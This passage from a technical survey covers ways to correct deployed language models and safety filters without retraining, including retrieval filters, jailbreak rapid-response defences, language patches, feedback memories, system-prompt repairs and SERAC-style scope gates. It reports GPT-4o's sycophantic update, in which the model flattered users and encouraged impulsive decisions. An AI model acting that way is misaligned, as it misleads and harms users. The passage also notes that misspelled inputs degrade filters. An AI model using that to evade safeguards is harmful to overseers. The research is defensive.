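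The filter performed worse with unsuitable exemplars than with none. On clean I2P++ inputs, it scored 0.377 without exemplars and 0.229 with four exemplars from the original library. On Unsafe Diffusion, it scored 0.959 without exemplars and 0.917 with the original library. Like CASPER, Class-RAG retrieves exemplars even when none is relevant.

Altered spelling can also make the software retrieve irrelevant exemplars. One test caption describes a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces inside the words. The software retrieved exemplars about an old man telling stories, an old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child, presumably because the broken words distorted the embedding. Inputs with punctuation inside the words scored only 0.318 on I2P++, even with the full library.

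Chen and colleagues measured all these gains on inputs similar to the exemplars they had added. The exemplars came from 30% of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, and the test inputs came from the other 70%. The safe exemplars from I2P++ were photo captions, like the safe test inputs, so the filter may have improved partly by recognizing captions. Even the 212 exemplars were picked by clustering to represent more than 9,000 requests, an advantage a team would lack if it had just discovered a new kind of abuse and had only a handful of reports.

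### Inputs unlike anything in the library

Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, argue that retrieval limits a filter to the cases in its library, so they trained a small model to invent comparable cases itself. A larger model first analysed each training post alongside similar labelled posts, and the small model learned from these analyses. Once trained, the small model needs no library.

On a collection of Chinese posts that includes many ambiguous ones, Class-RAG had an average F1 score of 75.5, plain fine-tuning 84.2 and CARO 89.2. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). One post, which annotators had labelled as biased, said that people instinctively link Africa with poverty and Dubai with wealth. One retrieved case, about Asians inspiring Africa and Latin America, shared the post's subject but had nothing to do with stereotyping. CARO generated the example "Indians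 are all liars", which is on a different subject but also stereotypes a group.

But inventing cases doesn't work without the training. When Wu and colleagues had one untrained model invent cases and another use them, the average was 72.9, lower than Class-RAG's. Their result for Class-RAG also depends on how they rebuilt and trained it. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of Class-RAG on posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and found the opposite order, with Class-RAG slightly ahead of plain fine-tuning (an average recall of 78.6% against 76.6%). Each team was promoting its own rival to Class-RAG. A developer can't correct CARO by editing an entry, because it keeps its cases in its weights.

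*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) makes a related criticism of filters that retrieve past attacks. Such a filter can't store an attack until someone has encountered it, and it generalizes weakly to variants.

How weak the effect is depends on what developers do with the first few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get harmful output from a model trained to refuse. The researchers gave each defence a few observed examples of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar examples of each type for the defence to use. The researchers tested the defences on new attempts of the same types and on unseen variants.

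The strongest defence used this material to fine-tune a small filter placed in front of the main model. After one observed example of each type, it cut the success rate by 99.6% on the same types and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three protected models. Regular expressions written by a language model cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the same types, but lost much more of their effect on the variants. The defence closest to Class-RAG retrieved the five most similar examples and gave them to the filter. It held up better on variants than the regular expressions did, but fine-tuning did best.

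All the defences blocked more harmless queries than before. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned filter, whose threshold Peng and colleagues had adjusted to keep such refusals at their original rate. They had also trained it on harmless queries from the same collection as the test, which probably helped.

A library of examples therefore covers more failures if developers add generated variants of each failure as well as the failure itself. In these experiments, the number of generated examples mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them. But the 93.6% figure comes from a retrained filter, and Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, while real attackers can keep adapting until something works.

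### What to store

A library needs examples of both labels, even on topics where developers have only had to fix one kind of mistake. CaseLaw provides the clearest evidence because its stored cases directly determine the label. The software finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post, and each one that is similar enough votes for its own label. Lu and colleagues built libraries of 40,000 cases in which the largest of four risk labels had between one and eight times as many cases as the smallest. Average F1 fell from 83.8 in the balanced library to 69.3 in the most uneven one. Recall for the label with the worst results fell from 76.6% to 51.4% because the common labels outvoted it.

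Class-RAG's two-of-each rule prevents this outvoting, but it doesn't help if the nearest safe exemplar is about an unrelated topic. If a team adds ten unsafe exemplars about surgery and no safe ones, the filter will probably start blocking harmless requests about surgery. Wrongly blocked requests may also be harder to fix than missed unsafe ones, because Class-RAG followed unsafe exemplars much more readily than safe ones when Chen and colleagues reversed all the labels.

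The most useful safe exemplars are near-misses, requests that closely resemble an unsafe one but should get the opposite verdict. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested their value on a filter for AI agents, systems that can read private data and take actions. The filter learned only from simulated user reports of its mistakes. LiSA turned these reports into broad rules and added narrower ones wherever similar cases had opposite labels. For example, sharing information with a coworker is fine for routine coordination, but not if it includes a client's insurance details and the coworker has no clear need to know them. Without the narrower rules, the average F1 over three benchmarks fell from 0.962 to 0.931.

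Kim and colleagues also compared broad rules with stored cases. When the reports were correct, a system that retrieved past cases scored 0.891 and one that wrote broad rules scored 0.936, compared with 0.818 for the filter alone. When a fifth of the reports had the wrong label, the broad rules fell to 0.857, slightly below the stored cases at 0.863. A wrong rule can cause errors on many more inputs than a wrong case, which affects only inputs that resemble it. Stored cases are therefore safer where labels are doubtful, as they often are in moderation.

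The library should also cover as many different situations as possible. In CaseLaw, with label proportions held constant, the average F1 rose from 64.0 with 1,000 cases to 72.3 with 5,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. But when three quarters of the 40,000 belonged to groups of near-duplicates, it fell to 69.5. That library still held 17,240 distinct groups of cases but did worse than the library of 5,000, so the duplicates did more harm than just taking up space. Lu and colleagues suggest that many copies of a case can repeat the same labelling error and outvote the other cases. In Class-RAG, two copies of one exemplar would fill both places for their label. Chen and colleagues' clustering avoids most duplicates. For the added exemplars, however, they discarded any cluster with only one request, which a team looking for rare failures shouldn't do.

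Generated variants can easily be near-duplicates. A fine-tuned filter can learn from 1,000 similar examples, but a library that works by voting or has room for only four examples may work better with a few very different variants.

The evidence for storing explanations is weaker. Chen and colleagues didn't compare Class-RAG with and without them, although a similar addition to stored queries did help in OpenSearch-SQL. A language model wrote Class-RAG's explanations after being given the labels, so it justified the wrong ones too. One retrieved example had an error message ("fail to query metagen") instead of an explanation. CaseLaw also stores reasons, but they don't affect the vote and are only there so that people can audit its decisions. If the moderator who set a label also wrote a sentence explaining it, the next moderator would at least know what the case was supposed to cover.

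Another choice is which text to embed. Lu and colleagues tested three versions on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. The software recognized 64.6% of the unsafe posts when it embedded the whole post and 72.5% when it embedded a summary. Combining the summary with the post's topic and the original phrases most likely to break a rule raised this to 85.2%. A summary alone may leave out or soften the words that make a post unacceptable. To extract this information, Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on 100,000 annotated posts.

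### Retrieving the policy instead of examples

Moderators usually work from a written policy, and a filter can retrieve passages from that policy instead of past cases. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) describe such a system for hate speech, built by their company, Contextual AI. It finds the relevant parts of the policy and asks a language model whether a post violates them. On a public test with seven targeted groups, its F1 score was 0.988, close to the 0.996 of OpenAI's moderation filter.

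Willats and colleagues then added Trump voters, furries (people who identify with humanlike animal characters) and homeless people to the policy's list of protected groups. The system's F1 on posts about these groups was 0.972, but this is weak evidence that the edit worked, because OpenAI's filter scored 0.968 in its default configuration. Removing a group from the list was a better test. When they removed furries, the system correctly let through 456 of 460 posts about them, most of which it should have blocked under the earlier policy.

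The edits also changed how the system handled posts about Trump voters, who were still on the list of protected groups. With all three groups on the list, the system caught 333 of 354 attacks on Trump voters. It caught 306 after furries were removed and 301 after homeless people were removed. After furries were removed, it also blocked 26 of 106 harmless posts about Trump voters, up from 16. Willats and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping definitions or terms in the policy. Even a small policy edit should therefore be tested on groups it doesn't name.

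## Corrections written as rules, feedback or instructions

A written rule can state the condition under which a correction applies, while an example doesn't show which other inputs it covers. Consider this rule: "If the user asks for a nursery song and doesn't name a music service, play the video." It covers paraphrases and other nursery songs, but not "play baby shark on spotify". If the developers later decide that the rule should cover only one song, they can change the condition and keep the rest.

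Something still has to judge whether a rule's condition holds. Developers already put many conditional rules in prompts, and *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how language models carry them out, using examples such as "If the user mentions a refund, route to billing; else to support." Inside the models, the processing that judged the condition was separable from the processing that picked the action. The judging part worked in much the same way across languages and kinds of condition, but the action part was tied to particular words, so a tool that adjusts it would stop working if "refuse" were replaced with "decline".

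### Language patches

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) builds a similar division into a model. Each patch is a sentence of the form "If *condition*, then *consequence*". Some patches set the label, such as a rule that any review giving two stars is negative. Others supply a fact that the model lacks, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", and the model then predicts the label.

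Two trained components apply the patch. A gate estimates the probability *g* that the condition is true of the input *x*. An interpreter reads the input together with the consequence and makes a new prediction. The system then mixes this prediction with the original one:

prediction = *g*(*x*, *c*) × *I*(*x*, *q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)] × *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the original model's probability for each label, and *I*(*x*, *q*) is the interpreter's. Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% chance of being positive. If the gate gives a 90% chance that the patch applies, and the interpreter gives a 95% chance that the sentence is positive, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89%. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", the gate might give only a 5% chance that the patch applies. An original prediction of 10% positive would then rise to about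 14%, even if the interpreter's prediction were again 95%. When the library holds several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest *g*.

Murty and colleagues trained both components on invented reviews and patches generated from a few templates. To make the model use the patch, they applied the same technique as CASPER's numbered labels, replacing the important words with made-up ones such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meaning changed from one training item to the next. "The food at the restaurant was wug" is a good review or a bad one depending on the patch. The model could still have learned to predict the label from the patch while ignoring the review, so the team made sure that the patch's consequence alone gave no clue to the label. Without the made-up words, accuracy on tests that depended on the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

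In the controlled tests, the condition was more abstract than the input. One patch made any review negative if it described food as weird. It should apply to "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" but not to "The waiter was weird" or "The tacos were not weird". The tests compared the trained system with a regular expression and with simply pasting the rule into the prompt:

| | Correct when the patch applies | Prediction unchanged when it doesn't |
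|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | n/a |
| Regular expression | 50.0% | 100% |
| Rule pasted into the prompt | 68.7% | 63.8% |
| Gate and interpreter | 100% | 100% |

Pasting the rule changed more than a third of the predictions that should have stayed the same. Murty and colleagues found that the model tended to copy the label from the rule whether or not the rule's condition held.

The perfect scores come from short template sentences. On real restaurant reviews in which the food and the service differed, rules such as "if service is bad, then label is negative" got the required label 79.6% of the time, up from 53.5% for the same model without them. Where the rule didn't apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. Pasting left 97.6% of those predictions unchanged, a better result than in the template tests, but it got the required label only 55.7% of the time.

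### Patches that work only together

A second task was to decide whether a text describes two people as married. The model confused having a child with someone and being someone's child, and it treated widows as never having married. Extra training and seven patches for these errors together raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. The training alone had lowered the score to 61.4, so adding the patches raised it by 11.5 points.

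Used alone, most of the patches did harm:

| Condition | Label | F1 with this patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| The second person is the first's son | not married | 57.5 |
| The first person is the second's son | not married | 58.9 |
| They have a daughter | married | 61.9 |
| They have a son | married | 66.8 |
| The first person is the second's widow | married | 63.6 |
| The first person is the second's daughter | not married | 50.7 |
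| The second person is the first's daughter | not married | 49.4 |

Six of the seven patches scored below the original 65.5, and four scored below 61.4. Murty and colleagues explain that the gate's probabilities were too unreliable to show whether a patch applied, but often ranked the patches correctly. A lone patch therefore affected many texts that it didn't fit. With all seven in the library, a better-fitting patch usually had a higher probability and was used instead. A developer who tested each patch separately would have discarded most of a set that works.

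The full set also got some answers right by luck. When it changed a prediction, the chosen patch actually applied only 42.9% of the time. Among changes that produced the right answer, the patch applied 72.3% of the time.

Writing patches still saved labelling effort, since fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match them on this task and about as many on reviews that mention star ratings. On reviews with slang such as "bomb", 16 examples were enough, but the fine-tuned model then got worse at sentences that use the same words literally. However, the system can't combine patches. If one patch states that caviar is a food and another gives a rule about food, the system can use only one of them.

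### Pasted rules in newer models

Murty and colleagues used T5-large, a larger model from the same family as the one in CASPER. They also looked informally at GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, and saw the same problem with pasted rules. Since then, developers have trained models specifically to follow instructions, and many corrections now consist only of pasted text.

A model's size makes a large difference to how well it follows written instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) is a benchmark that pairs each of 300 questions with an instruction about how to reason, such as to write only in capital letters or without commas. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on it. The Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights followed the instruction 28.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the model with 7 billion weights, 71.3% for 14 billion and 87.0% for 72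 billion. These instructions always apply, so a rule that applies only sometimes may well be harder to follow.

Models can also mistake one rule for another. In one test from *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), models had to choose which of five formal rules matched a plain-language description. In one of the worst cases, the 14-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 model chose rule 22 every time the description matched rule 21. A library with many similar rules could cause the same confusion.

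### Feedback on how the model understood a request

Language patches need a developer who has studied the errors. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) is designed to collect corrections from ordinary users, who often can't correct an answer because they don't know the right one. GPT-3 therefore states how it understood the request along with its answer. When a user asks for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 might reply that the homophone of "good" is "wood". A user who wanted a synonym can spot the misunderstanding without knowing any synonyms, and can reply that "similar to" means "with similar meaning".

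The system stores this feedback under the question that caused it. When a user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the stored question, checks that it is similar enough, and adds the feedback to the new request. The prompt also includes a few worked examples of how to use feedback. GPT-3 then treats the request as one for a synonym and answers "amazed". The correction is a sentence, but it has no written condition for when it applies. As with an exemplar, that depends on how similar the new question is to an earlier one.

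Madaan and colleagues tested this on four tasks:

| Task | GPT-3 alone | With retrieved feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, antonyms and other word relations | 37% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 90% |
| Moral judgements, with a category such as "cheating" as feedback | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Moral judgements, with free text as feedback | 34.4% | 45.2% |

The first two rows show how often GPT-3 interpreted the request correctly. Madaan and colleagues observed that when it did, its answer was almost always right. These tasks suit the method because GPT-3 could already produce synonyms, and the main difficulty was the requests' unclear wording.

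The team also tried filling the prompt with the most recent feedback, whether or not it was relevant. This reached 80% on word relations and 91% on unscrambling, so the only benefit of retrieval on unscrambling was lower cost. The longer prompts were about three times as expensive.

Retrieval was harder for the moral judgements, because two situations can involve the same principle without sharing any words. For example, falsifying a time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party are both cases of lying to authority. An ordinary embedding search brought accuracy to only 38.5% on the free-text task. Madaan and colleagues trained another model to guess the feedback for a new situation, then searched for stored feedback that resembled the guess. This raised accuracy to the 45.2% shown in the table.

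They also examined a sample of cases in which GPT-3's stated understanding didn't match the reference. About 30% were correct but worded differently. In half, an unimportant detail had distracted the model, sometimes because of a poor retrieval, and another 18% were plain retrieval failures. GPT-3 interpreted one message, from a 20-year-old who kept forgetting simple spellings and bumping into things, as being about suicide, while the reference was about seeking medical attention.

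No real users took part. The feedback was simulated from the datasets' annotations, so it was accurate and in good faith. The tests also involved one user at a time, and the system has no way to resolve a disagreement between users about what "similar to" means. Madaan and colleagues saw the memory as a stopgap between rounds of retraining that could use the collected feedback.

### One explanation for many errors

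If a few explanations cover most of a model's errors, a team can put them in every prompt instead of using retrieval. FLEx takes this approach. It runs the model on training problems, collects the wrong answers, and uses a clustering algorithm to group them by the model's internal representation of each problem and answer. A person then writes an explanation of what went wrong in the most central error of each group.

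To test an explanation, the annotator adds it to the problem and the model's wrong answer, then checks whether the model now answers correctly. If it doesn't, the annotator rewrites the explanation, and after several failures moves on to another error from the group. Between 4 and 11 explanations were enough for each combination of model and benchmark.

GPT-4o mini, a separate language model, then writes 50 summaries of the explanations. To choose among them, the software measures how adding each explanation changes the model's internal representation of the problem and how adding a summary changes it. Each change is a list of numbers, and the score of a summary *s* is

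*J*(*s*) = Σ *w*ᵢ cos(Δ*f*ᵢ, Δ*s*ᵢ),

where Δ*f*ᵢ is the change from explanation *i*, Δ*s*ᵢ is the change from the summary on the same problem, and *w*ᵢ is the share of errors in that group. A high score means that the summary moves the model in nearly the same direction as the full explanations, especially for common errors. The winner goes in front of every new problem. It adds an average of 162 tokens (words or pieces of words).

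Avsian and colleagues compared this with asking the model to reason step by step. They used ReasonIF, GSM8K (school mathematics) and CounterBench (questions about what would have happened if something had been different). The figures are average changes in percentage points over the eleven models:

| What the prompt adds | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of tested explanations (FLEx) | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
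| The same explanations, not summarized | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary of untested explanations | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions only | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| The most similar solved problem, retrieved | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |

Testing and summarizing both seem to matter a lot. But GPT-4o mini wrote the untested explanations and people wrote the tested ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the testing. The last row is the closest to an exemplar library. Retrieval did better on mathematics, where one short text probably can't cover the many ways to go wrong, and it often did better with the smallest models. For example, it raised the mathematics score of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion weights from 50.3% to 69.4%, while FLEx reached 53.4%.

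Larger models made better use of the general advice. Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters improved from 71.3% to 95.0% on ReasonIF. The prompt already contained the instruction, so the summary must have helped the model follow it.

Some of the advice also carried over to other models. Avsian and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5, with 7 billion weights, the CounterBench summaries written for ten other models. Nine raised its score by 0.9 to 6.7 points, and one made almost no difference. Qwen's own summary raised its score by 8.1 points.

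### Correcting the first wrong step

Software that can check each step of an answer can also write the corrections. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, did this for models that plan routes and solve block puzzles. Their simplest task is to walk from one room to another on an eight-by-eight grid. The prompt includes a map, yet when DeepSeek V3 received only the problem and instructions, 84% of its plans left the grid or went through a wall.

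In Kumar and Cohen's method, the model writes out its plan in a fixed format, and a simulator finds the first illegal move. The software adds the right answer for that step to the prompt, for example that from square (3, 4) the legal moves are north and south. It ignores everything after the first illegal move, because a plan that has gone through a wall no longer describes a possible position. The corrections accumulate over a set of training problems, and the prompt then stays fixed.

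With corrections from 60 problems, 89% of DeepSeek V3's plans were legal, and all of these reached the goal. The best competing method, which took a vote among five attempts, produced 59% legal plans. Part of the gain came from the new format, which gave 40% before any corrections. Retrieving whole solutions to similar problems worked badly, producing 21% legal plans with about 20,000 characters of text, compared with about 2,000 for the corrections. Most steps in a complete solution are ones the model would have got right anyway.

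These corrections are closer to small exemplars than to rules, but Kumar and Cohen also tested them as plain sentences. They used software to turn each first error into a short planning note, then added the notes to an ordinary prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. On 10-by-10 mazes, the share of legal plans rose from 26% to 63% with a map in the prompt, and from 4% to 55% without one. With corrections in the special format, the share on the same kind of maze was 59% with a map and 32% without one. The two prompts differed in other ways, but there is no sign that writing the corrections as ordinary sentences made them less effective.

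The choice of which errors to correct matters. When Kumar and Cohen replaced the first errors with correct steps chosen at random, the share of plans that reached the goal fell from 30% to 8% with the special format and no map. With a map, it fell only from 57% to 51%.

Plans got gradually worse as more of the corrections were wrong. With a map, 57% of plans were legal when every correction was right and 36% when the researchers had randomly altered half of them. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the corrections in place of the simulator, 35% of plans were legal. So a team without a simulator can't assume that a stronger model's corrections will work as well.

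Correcting single steps also does little to help a model plan ahead. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, 46% of DeepSeek V3's corrected plans were legal but only 20% solved the puzzle.

### Showing the model its wrong answers

*Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that showing a model its mistakes along with the corrections hurt performance, although the researchers had expected it to help. The paper tested this on 17 text classification datasets with four models of six to eight billion weights. An ordinary prompt had eight examples, each with a text and its correct label. The corrective prompt also showed the label the model had predicted for each example. It ended with a new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to give the corrected label.

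The corrective prompt did about as well as the ordinary one when none of the eight predictions were wrong. It did worse as the number of wrong predictions rose, and the difference was statistically significant once a quarter were wrong. A preliminary check with a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the swapped labels confused the model about the task. If all eight examples show a prediction followed by a different label, the model may also have learned that its first prediction is always wrong, which would lead it to change correct answers. The prompt also contains no explanation of why "positive" should have been "negative" for a given text.

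The more successful corrections supplied that missing information. MemPrompt's feedback explains what the user meant, and FLEx's summaries draw on explanations of the errors. The planning corrections give no reasons, but they specify what was allowed at the step that failed. None of these methods requires the model to infer the lesson from a wrong label next to a right one. The negative result for pairing labels this way comes from short classification tasks, though, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say the approach might still help with multi-step reasoning.

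In the ordinary prompts, examples that the model had originally got wrong were no more useful than others. This suggests that filling an exemplar library with hard cases has no general benefit. Retrieving a past failure when a similar input arrives may still help, since the examples tested here were chosen at random, not for their similarity to the new text.

### Repairs to a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation. Changing it is the quickest written fix for a consumer chatbot. It is also the broadest, because the change reaches every user and nothing limits it to the inputs that need correcting.

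OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a repair. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the new prompt was needed only for a short time.

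OpenAI traces the problem to training. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the original system message "had unintended behavior effects". The part of the old prompt that Willison quotes told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. The repair may therefore have worked partly by removing a bad instruction.

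How much the written fix helped is unknown. OpenAI's account gives no figure, and the rollback followed within a day. OpenAI's launch checks also had no test for sycophancy, and without one a team can't easily tell whether a written fix has worked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* nevertheless lists changes to both training and system prompts among the next steps.

OpenAI made another prompt repair in 2026, after its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour such words, and the habit spread to answers that didn't use that personality. When OpenAI found the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex,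 OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction against them to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The instruction suppresses the goblin references but leaves the underlying habit in the model's weights, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the references back. That is easier than removing a habit from the weights.

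An instruction that looks just as harmless can also cause spillover. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added one to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy. InfoQ (2026) reports that it limited text between tool calls (requests to run other software) to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later found a 3% drop for two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The company says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, an effect that testing each line separately could have missed.

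According to notes by Willison, Anthropic has since shortened Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, and lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the latest models' work.

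## Deciding which inputs a fix applies to

A line in a system prompt applies to every conversation, but a stored fix should apply only to inputs in its scope, and a gate has to identify those inputs. If the gate misses one, the original error remains. If it applies the fix to an input outside the scope, the fix interferes with an answer that was probably already right.

Even a gate that sounds accurate can fire wrongly more often than rightly, because inputs in scope are usually rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, and 200 of them are in the scope of the Baby Shark fix. The gate catches 90% of those and fires wrongly on only 0.1% of the rest. It then makes 180 right interventions and about 1,000 wrong ones. The share of interventions that are right is

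precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*e*),

where *π* is the share of requests in scope, *r* is the share of those that the gate catches, and *e* is the rate at which it fires on other requests. Here the precision is 180/1,180, or about 15%. For 90% of its interventions to be right, the gate could afford only 20 wrong ones, which is one for every 50,000 requests outside the scope.

The wrong interventions appear in the log of affected requests, but the 20 missed requests are much harder to find because they are scattered among almost 999,000 that didn't trigger the fix. A random sample of 1,000 of those requests would probably include none of the 20. Reading the requests that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it won't find any that the gate scored far too low.

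### Similar wording and shared scope

A fixed similarity threshold catches many paraphrases that an exact-match gate misses. But similarity only measures how alike two texts are, and whether a correction applies to an input depends on whether it determines the right answer. The first two pairs below are search queries from *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026). The others come from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022).

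| Stored text | New text | Does the stored answer or correction apply? |
|---|---|---|
| credit cards for horrible credit | credit card for very bad credit | Yes |
| best workout routine to lose weight | best workout plan for weight loss | Yes |
| There have been 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States | There have been 111,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States | No |
| What type of submarine was USS Lawrence (DD-8) classified as? | What type of submarine was USS Sumner (DD-333) classified as? | No |
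| What type of submarine was USS Lawrence (DD-8) classified as? | True or false: USS Lawrence (DD-8) was a Paulding-class destroyer | Yes |

The two pairs of search queries have similarities of 0.93 and 0.89, so the 0.9 threshold from the Baby Shark example would reject the second pair. The two death tolls differ in a single number, which an embedding may not capture reliably. The question about USS Sumner looks more like the stored question than the true-or-false question does, but only the true-or-false question depends on the correction.

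Larger-scale evidence comes from semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer instead of running the model when a new request is similar enough to an old one. A cache has a different purpose from a hotfix but needs the same kind of gate. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined matches among 45,000 classification prompts. The average similarity was 0.84 when the stored answer was right for the new prompt and 0.85 when it was wrong. The data include only prompts that the cache had sent to the model, which excludes many of the clearest matches and probably exaggerates the overlap. But the best threshold also varied between stored prompts, from 0.71 to 1.0, so any single threshold would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

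### SERAC and its trained gate

Mitchell and colleagues built SERAC to learn the scope of a fix from examples. It leaves the original model alone and adds three parts:

- The edit memory stores each correction as text, such as a question with its new answer.
- The scope classifier estimates the probability *g*(*z*, *x*) that an input *x* is in the scope of a stored edit *z*.
- The counterfactual model, a separate and usually small language model, reads an edit and an input, and answers as the edit requires.

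When an input arrives, SERAC finds the edit *z*\* with the highest probability, *β* = *g*(*z*\*, *x*). Its output is

*f*(*x*) if *β* < 0.5, and *h*(*z*\*, *x*) if *β* ≥ 0.5,

where *f* is the original model and *h* is the counterfactual model. The gate is a switch, unlike the one for language patches, which mixes two predictions in proportion to its probability. If the classifier gives "put on baby shark for the kids" a probability of 0.92, the counterfactual model writes the parse. If it gives "play baby shark on spotify" 0.3, the original model does.

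The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and an input, each labelled as in or out of scope. One version computes a separate embedding for each text and sets the probability that the input is in scope to *β* = *e*^(−*d*²), where *d* is the straight-line distance between the embeddings. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83, which is still a fixed threshold, but training has arranged the embeddings so that distance reflects scope. Another version reads the edit and the input together, which is more accurate but requires a separate calculation for every edit in the memory.

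Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with ten edits at a time. In the easy test, the in-scope questions were paraphrases and the out-of-scope questions were random. The hard test added in-scope questions that need some reasoning, such as the true-or-false question about USS Lawrence. Its out-of-scope questions were ones whose embeddings were close to the edit's, such as the question about USS Sumner. A third test used new evidence to update a model that checks factual claims. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of in-scope inputs answered correctly, and the second is the share of out-of-scope inputs whose answer changed:

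| Method | Easy questions | Hard questions | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 57.2% / 5.4% | 32.1% / 10.9% | 60.1% / 0.2% |
| MEND, a trained editor of weights | 82.3% / 18.7% | 47.8% / 25.5% | 59.8% / 2.1% |
| Lookup of the nearest stored answer | 94.4% / 5.1% | 51.5% / 13.2% | 56.5% / 1.0% |
| SERAC | 98.6% / 0.9% | 91.3% / 2.8% | 87.7% / 5.1% |

Lookup, which returns a stored answer if the new input is close enough, did nearly as well as SERAC on paraphrases. On the hard questions it fell to 51.5%, partly because many of them need a different answer from the stored one. For example, the answer to a question about USS Lawrence is "False", which doesn't appear in the edit.

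Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the classifier that decides whether an edit applies. On the hard test, it recognized 98.5% of the easy in-scope questions but only 85.5% of those that needed reasoning. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of the reasoning questions correctly when it received them, so deciding whether an edit applied was harder than applying it. In fact-checking, the classifier wrongly marked 29.4% of the hard out-of-scope claims as in scope. One hard example paired an edit stating how many teams the AFC, an American football conference, had sent to the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018 with an almost identical out-of-scope claim that covered the period only to 2017.

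The classifier also fired on 0.4% of the easy out-of-scope questions. At that rate, a million unrelated requests would produce 4,000 wrong interventions, though the true number could be much lower because real traffic may contain fewer requests that resemble an edit. A wrong intervention in SERAC usually produces a wrong answer, since the counterfactual model answered only 12.3% of the easy out-of-scope questions and 4.2% of the hard ones correctly.

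Reading the edit and the input together reduced these errors. On the hard questions, it raised the share of correct in-scope answers from 92.1% to 98.3% and cut changes outside the scope from 2.9% to 0.9%. In fact-checking, where many claims differ only in a number or a date, it cut those changes from 24.7% to 7.4%. But the whole system took 19 milliseconds per fact-checking input, compared with 7 for the original model alone. With the faster classifier, SERAC added only 5 milliseconds to the question-answering model's 87.

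Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods with 1, 5, 25 and 75 edits applied at once. SERAC's results hardly declined as the number of edits grew. With 75 edits, MEND changed answers outside the edits' scope at a higher rate than it answered correctly within it. The test used the easy questions, so it doesn't show how well the gate separates 75 edits that resemble one another.

SERAC doesn't need access to the original model's weights, and a trained editor worked almost equally well with T5 models of different sizes. The obstacle for a small team is the training data. Training requires many edits, with examples of inputs inside and outside their scope, and a handful of bug reports won't be enough.

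### A language model as the gate

Developers can put the fix and the new input in a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model whether the fix applies, without training a classifier for the task. This method may cover the widest range of cases because the model can take into account implied cases and exceptions that similarity measures miss.

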